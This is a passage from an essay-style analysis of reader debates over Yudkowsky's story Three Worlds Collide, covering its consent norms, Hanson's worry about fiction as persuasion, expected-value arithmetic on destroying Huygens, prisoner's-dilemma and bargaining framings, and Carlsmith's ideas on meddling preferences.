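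Many readers were as shocked as the Confessor. Some tried to make the idea harmless, for instance by supposing that "rape" now meant something like a tickle fight. Another reader replied that this missed the point, since the future was supposed to be shocking. Another objected that Yudkowsky had used the word in passing, without thinking about rape as a way to torture and dominate women. He explained that he had imagined a society that had moved the boundaries of consent rather than abolished them, and according to a note at the end of the instalment, he supports the law as it stands.

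To people who would accept the offer, this history makes the crew's sacrifice look less worthwhile. If human values can change this much in five hundred years without any aliens, destroying Huygens protects a set of values that may not last. One commenter doubted that losing romantic troubles would be a much bigger change than the one humanity had already made. Another argued that a society that lets people impose their idea of fun on others has no principled grounds for objecting to the Superhappies.

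Other readers drew the opposite conclusion. One thought the new sexual norms were supposed to be abhorrent, for the same reasons that letting the Superhappies alter human values would be. On this reading, the example is a warning about losing a value. Someone replied that the Superhappies had never seemed especially abhorrent.

The Confessor's earlier behaviour is hard to reconcile with what he does in the True Ending. When the young shocked him, he let them decide, and he now calls them "the beautiful and shining children". If he had acted on his horror then, he would have prevented a world he has come to love. Someone who favours the offer can ask why he trusts his horror of the Superhappies now.

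The young changed their own society and left him free to disapprove of it, but the Superhappies would also change the people who disapprove. And people who know that their grandchildren's values will differ from their own can still resist a particular change that they think is bad.

### Whether to trust the story

On the day the epilogue appeared, the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote for Overcoming Bias alongside Yudkowsky, commented that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, so a good writer can change them by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order (Hanson, 2009). He assumed that Yudkowsky had chosen his dilemmas to lead readers towards his own views, and saw no reason to think those views better than any other novelist's. He would trust explicit academic argument more.

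Yudkowsky replied that he had set out his explicit arguments before he published the story, and had presented the Superhappies' case in the best possible light. Hanson answered that readers should not lower their guard just because an author has argued more openly elsewhere. Yudkowsky then defended fiction as a form of argument. He called *Uncle Tom's Cabin* a valid argument against slavery because it makes readers feel what a slave feels, and sympathy is part of how humans judge right and wrong. He also thought abstract argument was easier to abuse, since anyone can say that slavery is good for the slave, but it is harder to write a believable story in which it is. He conceded that fiction can get past a reader's critical faculties.

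A commenter called Yvain was not convinced. He wrote that a novel about a girl who dies working in a sweatshop would be just as moving, but that the arguments for sweatshops are harder to turn into a novel, so a reader would see only a small part of the question. Hanson doubted that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* had changed many slaveholders' minds.

Several readers thought the story was less fair to the Superhappies than Yudkowsky believed. One agreed that he had given them good arguments but thought he had not given them a good ending. The True Ending and its epilogue are full of events and characters, while the Normal Ending is a single short part about people who think their future is horrible. Yet at least one reader favoured the Superhappies more after reading the story, so if Yudkowsky was trying to turn readers against them, he did not always succeed.

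One commenter also objected that the story leaves out its most important argument. Because the crew destroys Huygens but not Earth, the reader has to believe that being altered is worse than fifteen billion deaths, but not bad enough to justify destroying Earth and scattering humanity. The commenter could not find a reason for either judgement in the story or in earlier posts.

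## What the choice turns on: numbers, fair bargaining and consent

Part of the missing argument is that the Superhappies would alter every human alive, and a small loss to each person could add up to more harm than the fifteen billion deaths the crew causes.

### How much alteration would have to cost

Let N be the number of humans, k the number who die at Huygens, and p the chance that the escape lasts. Let d be the share of a life's value that a person loses by being altered. If d is 10%, altering ten people is as bad as killing one.

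If humanity accepts the offer, the total loss is Nd. If the crew destroys Huygens, k people lose everything. The escape fails with probability 1 − p, and then the Superhappies alter the remaining N − k people anyway, so the expected loss is k + (N − k)(1 − p)d. This is smaller than Nd when

(N − k)pd > k(1 − d)

The left side is the value the crew can expect to save among the survivors. The right side is what the dead lose beyond what alteration would have cost them. Destroying Huygens therefore comes out ahead when d is greater than k / (k + (N − k)p). With k at fifteen billion, d has to exceed these values:

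| Number of humans (N) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 billion | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 1.5 trillion | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 15 trillion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The figures are illustrative, because Yudkowsky never says how many humans there are. *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* describes a billion starlines leading away from the Sun, which leave room for trillions of people, but opening a starline is expensive and he doesn't say how many humans have opened. If there are 15 trillion people, someone who thinks alteration would take away a five-hundredth of what makes life good should side with the crew at even odds. But if the readers who would accept the offer are right that life would be no worse, d is zero or less, and no population is large enough to justify the deaths.

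The commenter who suggested 15 trillion also thought suicides might outnumber the dead of Huygens if humanity accepted. With that many people, one suicide in a thousand would be enough, and a quarter of Akon's crew kill themselves in the Normal Ending.

The same arithmetic applies to the President's demand for nine hours. Suppose that alteration removes half of a life's value, that the escape has a 50% chance of succeeding if the crew acts at once, and that a delay would let everyone leave Huygens. With 150 billion humans, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of escape by less than 15 percentage points. With 15 trillion, the limit is 0.15 points. When her Confessor objects to any added risk, the President screams at her, asking if she means "shut up and multiply", Yudkowsky's slogan for trusting arithmetic over feelings. The Confessor's objection is reasonable if humanity is enormous,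 but hard to defend if Huygens holds a tenth of it.

One commenter rejected this way of counting. This person would have declined the offer if it were a gift, but could not imagine choosing fifteen billion deaths over accepting it, and doubted that the number of humans elsewhere would matter. The commenter thought that doing something bad to two people is less than twice as bad as doing it to one, and that the total may approach a limit as the number of people grows. For example, if each further victim counted half as much as the one before, the total could never reach twice the harm to one person. If the limit for alteration is less bad than fifteen billion deaths, then no number of humans elsewhere can justify the crew's decision.

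This avoids the conclusion that a tiny harm can outweigh anything if it happens to enough people. But if deaths count in the same way, the last billion deaths at Huygens add less to the total harm than the first billion did, and perhaps very little. People horrified by what the crew did are unlikely to accept that.

### Whether the escape would last

Several readers thought the Superhappies would find humanity again. One expected them to expand so fast that they would soon find another route. This reader would have accepted the deal even without that risk. Others thought the Superhappies might learn to travel without starlines, or might already have a way to stop a star from exploding.

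Since starlines have nothing to do with distance in ordinary space, the Superhappies could not find humans by searching the stars near Huygens. Yudkowsky also answered that it was not clear they were expanding as fast as they could. Humans could speed up their own growth too, with automated nannies and creches. A reader replied that exponential growth soon overcomes any improbability. Forty doublings multiply a number by about a trillion, so if the Superhappies kept doubling the number of starlines they explored, they would probably find humans before long, even if each starline had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to them. Faster human growth would also give the Superhappies more human worlds to find.

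Yudkowsky conceded part of this. If civilisations grow exponentially and there are more than a few to start with, they should have run into each other long ago. He made that the story's version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens. Perhaps advanced civilisations discover somewhere else to go and abandon the starlines, where strangers might find and blackmail them. If the Superhappies do the same, the escape could be permanent. Yudkowsky said that it still wouldn't protect humanity from other aliens, if anyone ever dared to follow a nova again.

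He also had to explain why such an intelligent species left Huygens unguarded. He wrote that the Superhappies had no forces close enough to secure it in time, since the Babyeaters came first. They were also unsure whether destroying Akon's ship would prompt Huygens to blow itself up. Although they think fast, they are bad at predicting minds they cannot have sex with. Akon believed what he told them, so many ways of detecting a lie would have failed.

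Escape also carries a risk that the calculation leaves out. The Lord Pilot encrypts the method so that only one scientific official can read it, but anyone who hears about Huygens can now guess that a star can be blown up. One reader wondered how humanity would survive the next few months. Another compared the discovery to the atomic bomb and assumed that Akon's society already had ways of controlling such weapons, but added that an attack on the Sun would shatter humanity for good.

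### Is refusing the offer a defection?

Akon sees his decision as part of a prisoner's dilemma among the three species rather than a matter of counting lives. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) gives each player 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

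The usual illustration of the prisoner's dilemma involves two arrested criminals. Yudkowsky thought it misleading, because people care at least a little about a partner in crime and do not want to betray him. In his version, four billion people are dying of a disease, and a machine would use the only cure to make paperclips. If both sides cooperate, two billion people live and the machine gains two paperclips. If only the humans defect, three billion live and the machine gains none. Defecting seems right, but if both sides defect, only one billion people live. Humans can be sure that their values are better than the machine's and still do worse by refusing to cooperate.

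Akon assumes that any species among the stars has learned to cooperate, since "if you couldn't cooperate, you'd just destroy your own stars". He made the same assumption about the Babyeaters in *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, when he left his ship's deflectors down because theirs were down. The Lord Pilot pointed out that the Babyeaters lost nothing by leaving theirs down, as the humans could break any shield they put up. The Superhappies are the stronger side when they offer to change themselves, and Akon gets the impression that they would have made the same offer if they were weaker. He feels humanity can only respond in kind.

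If the meeting is a prisoner's dilemma, these are its outcomes:

| | Superhappies cooperate | Superhappies defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | Both species change | Superhappies alter humans and stay as they are |
| **Humans defect** | Humans stay as they are, while Superhappies adopt human tastes and share technology | Humans destroy Huygens and neither species changes |

One commenter argued that the True Ending does not fit the prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but the crew shows the opposite preference by destroying Huygens. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the Superhappies' cooperation meant changing themselves, or giving away technology, and leaving humans alone, which they never offered to do.

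The commenter is right that calling refusal a defection cannot settle whether to refuse. Whether humans prefer a destroyed Huygens to the compromise depends on N, p and d, and people who disagree about d will disagree about which game they are playing. Akon's reasoning works for someone who thinks alteration does very little harm, but the Lord Pilot sees no mutual benefit to protect.

Even the Lord Pilot should want something better than the True Ending, in which humanity loses fifteen billion people and the Superhappies lose any chance to help human children. One reader thought that both sides could have done better if humans could have safely told the Superhappies about the threat to Huygens and used it to bargain. But the Superhappies could destroy the ship once they heard the threat. For bargaining to be safe, they would have needed a policy of sparing people who make such threats, which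 would encourage more threats.

### What would make the offer fair

Several readers did not believe that the Superhappies had cooperated. One asked how the Superhappies could call an offer fair when they had written and accepted it themselves but the Babyeaters had rejected it. This reader argued that the Superhappies should have kept offering more until they reached terms the Babyeaters would accept, even if the Superhappies would not. The two species could then have negotiated between those terms and the original ones. To this reader, it seemed less nice to make an offer that the Babyeaters were expected to refuse, and then blow up the Babyeaters' ship, than to do anything the Babyeaters had done to the other two crews.

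Another reader imagined the positions reversed, with advanced Babyeaters offering primitive Superhappies a one-sided compromise and destroying their ship when they refused. Few people would call that cooperation. The reader concluded that humans should cooperate with the Babyeaters, who had shown goodwill, and defect against the Superhappies, whatever anyone thought of either species' moral system.

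Yudkowsky replied that, from the Superhappies' standpoint, the Babyeaters had already defected by refusing to compromise. As far as the Superhappies can tell, they are offering everyone good terms in a trade of one kind of value for another. They aren't attached to their present selves as humans are, and they don't care much about who makes a decision. This explains why they think the offer is fair, but it doesn't give the Babyeaters or humans a reason to agree.

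Whether an offer is fair depends partly on what happens if the parties don't agree. In the standard theory of bargaining, which John Nash set out in 1950, nobody accepts a deal that leaves them worse off than no deal. If each species would otherwise go home unchanged, the offer fails this test for the Babyeaters and for any humans who would rather stay as they are. If the Superhappies would otherwise alter them by force and give nothing in return, almost any compensation passes, but only because the Superhappies have made the alternative so bad. A commenter on *In Praise of Baby-Eating* complained that the Superhappies present "the illusion of a choice", in which humans have to eat their children in exchange for art and jokes.

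The threat also makes it less clear that the crew broke an agreement. Akon said only that he was inclined to accept and that other humans might decide differently. A commenter on *Three Worlds Decide* thought that refusing would have meant instant death, so saying yes put off the decision to defect. People do not usually hold someone to a promise made under that kind of pressure, although Akon would have kept his.

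The Superhappies can answer that going home unchanged was never an acceptable alternative, because Babyeater children would go on dying. The crew agrees. If suffering inside another society can justify overriding its refusal, then bargaining theory cannot determine whether the offer was legitimate, and the dispute is about when one society may interfere in another.

### Stopping torture and correcting a way of life

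The crew destroyed Huygens rather than the star where the three species met, so that the Superhappies could still reach the Babyeaters. The commenter Zargon described this as giving up billions of human lives so that the Superhappies could do to the Babyeaters exactly what they had planned for humans. Zargon called this "a massive failure of humanity's morals" and was struck that nobody aboard questioned the trade.

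The human crew had itself considered forcing change on the Babyeaters. Before the Superhappies explain their terms, the officers summarise the crew's best suggestions. Humans would ask the Superhappies to alter the children's minds so that they would not grow up wanting to eat their own young. The humans would also sterilise the adults and imprison any who resisted. If that cost too much, they would kill most of them and keep enough in prison to pass on the culture. Akon says this is "not too bad", then asks what the Superhappies are supposed to do with humans. His crew had already noticed that humans might get the same treatment.

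In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) discusses how people should treat others, including AI systems, whose values differ from theirs. Clippy is a nickname for an AI that wants only paperclips. Carlsmith imagines a sect of law-abiding humans who fill their own garages with paperclips. Others may think this wasteful, but it is the sect's own business. He calls the wish to stop them a "meddling preference" because it concerns what people do within a space that properly belongs to them.

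Such boundaries do not protect everything. Parents may not torture their children in their own home, and a state's borders do not entitle it to commit genocide. Carlsmith thinks crossing a boundary is often justifiable because it prevents a worse violation inside. He notes that Yudkowsky chose aliens who eat conscious, suffering children rather than aliens who spend their resources on something pointless. Carlsmith's argument suggests that humans should mostly have left the Babyeaters alone if they had been peaceful paperclip makers who never suffered.

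On this account, the crew can oppose forced change for humans and still support rescuing the Babyeater children, because the parents' devotion to the custom doesn't mean their children consent to it. A reader calculated from the story's figures that nearly half of all living Babyeaters are dying in severe pain at any moment. Each adult eats about ten children a year and each child takes about a month to die, so there is almost one dying child for every adult. After rereading the story, Zargon also saw value in transforming the Babyeaters and no longer found either ending so tragic.

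But the Superhappies also plan to take away the Babyeaters' embarrassment and romantic troubles, which has nothing to do with saving children from being digested. Carlsmith's distinction does not excuse that part, and the crew sacrifices Huygens to let the whole plan go ahead. Zargon's charge of a double standard is right to that extent. The crew might answer that it could not get the rescue without the rest, but nobody aboard the ship asks whether it could.

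### Which side human pain falls on

An adult who wants to keep the ability to feel pain is making a choice about their own life. The Superhappies suffer when they learn of it, but on Carlsmith's account, being upset by someone else's choice does not justify overriding it. A commenter on *In Praise of Baby-Eating* wondered why a species so willing to change its own morality did not change it to accept some human pain.

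Children are a harder case. Replying to Carlsmith, the reader tailcalled pointed out that adults also make children go to school, get vaccinated and eat what they are told. Boundaries alone do not distinguish these practices from abuse, so people judge by how much harm they think each does, and they disagree bitterly about that. The Superhappies, who have abolished pain, set the threshold for harm far lower than humans do.

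Peter Watts raised the same problem in the comments on his own blog. He imagined limiting someone to two bowls of rice a day, which a starving person would welcome but Bill Gates would suffer from. Watts concluded that it is dangerous to treat one's own expectations as a universal standard, an objection that applies to humans who judge the Babyeaters as well as to Superhappies who judge humans. Another commenter answered that suffering should be judged by how it feels to the sufferer, not by how much it revolts an observer. The Babyeaters still fail that test, because their children are in agony by any standard, but it gives the Superhappies much less reason to intervene over a scraped knee or a first broken heart.

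It does give them a reason to help the ten-year-old with a broken finger. Many humans would recognise that withholding pain relief from a screaming child is harmful, and outsiders could stop it by insisting on better anaesthetics. That reason would not entitle them to remove pain from every adult, or to change what people find embarrassing. The Superhappies might reply that only removing the capacity for pain would protect every child, and that no child agreed to be born with it. But children could not agree to the alteration in advance either, and humans who grew up able to feel pain could still ask for the alteration later.

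Carlsmith's account of self-defence also counts against the crew. He describes self-defence as a reason to do things to an attacker that would otherwise be wrong, such as killing them when this is necessary and proportionate. The people of Huygens lived on the Superhappies' route to the rest of humanity, but they were not attacking anyone. The Confessor says he is stepping in front of a bullet, and the crew does choose to die, but it makes the same choice for fifteen billion others.

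The Normal Ending does not settle what the people of Huygens would have chosen, since many humans there kill themselves and many others wait for the Superhappies. Some might have agreed to die so that the rest of humanity could stay as it was, and others might have preferred alteration to death, but the crew never asked them. Even the President's Confessor, who let the plan go ahead, had not heard the terms that the colony's destruction was meant to avoid.
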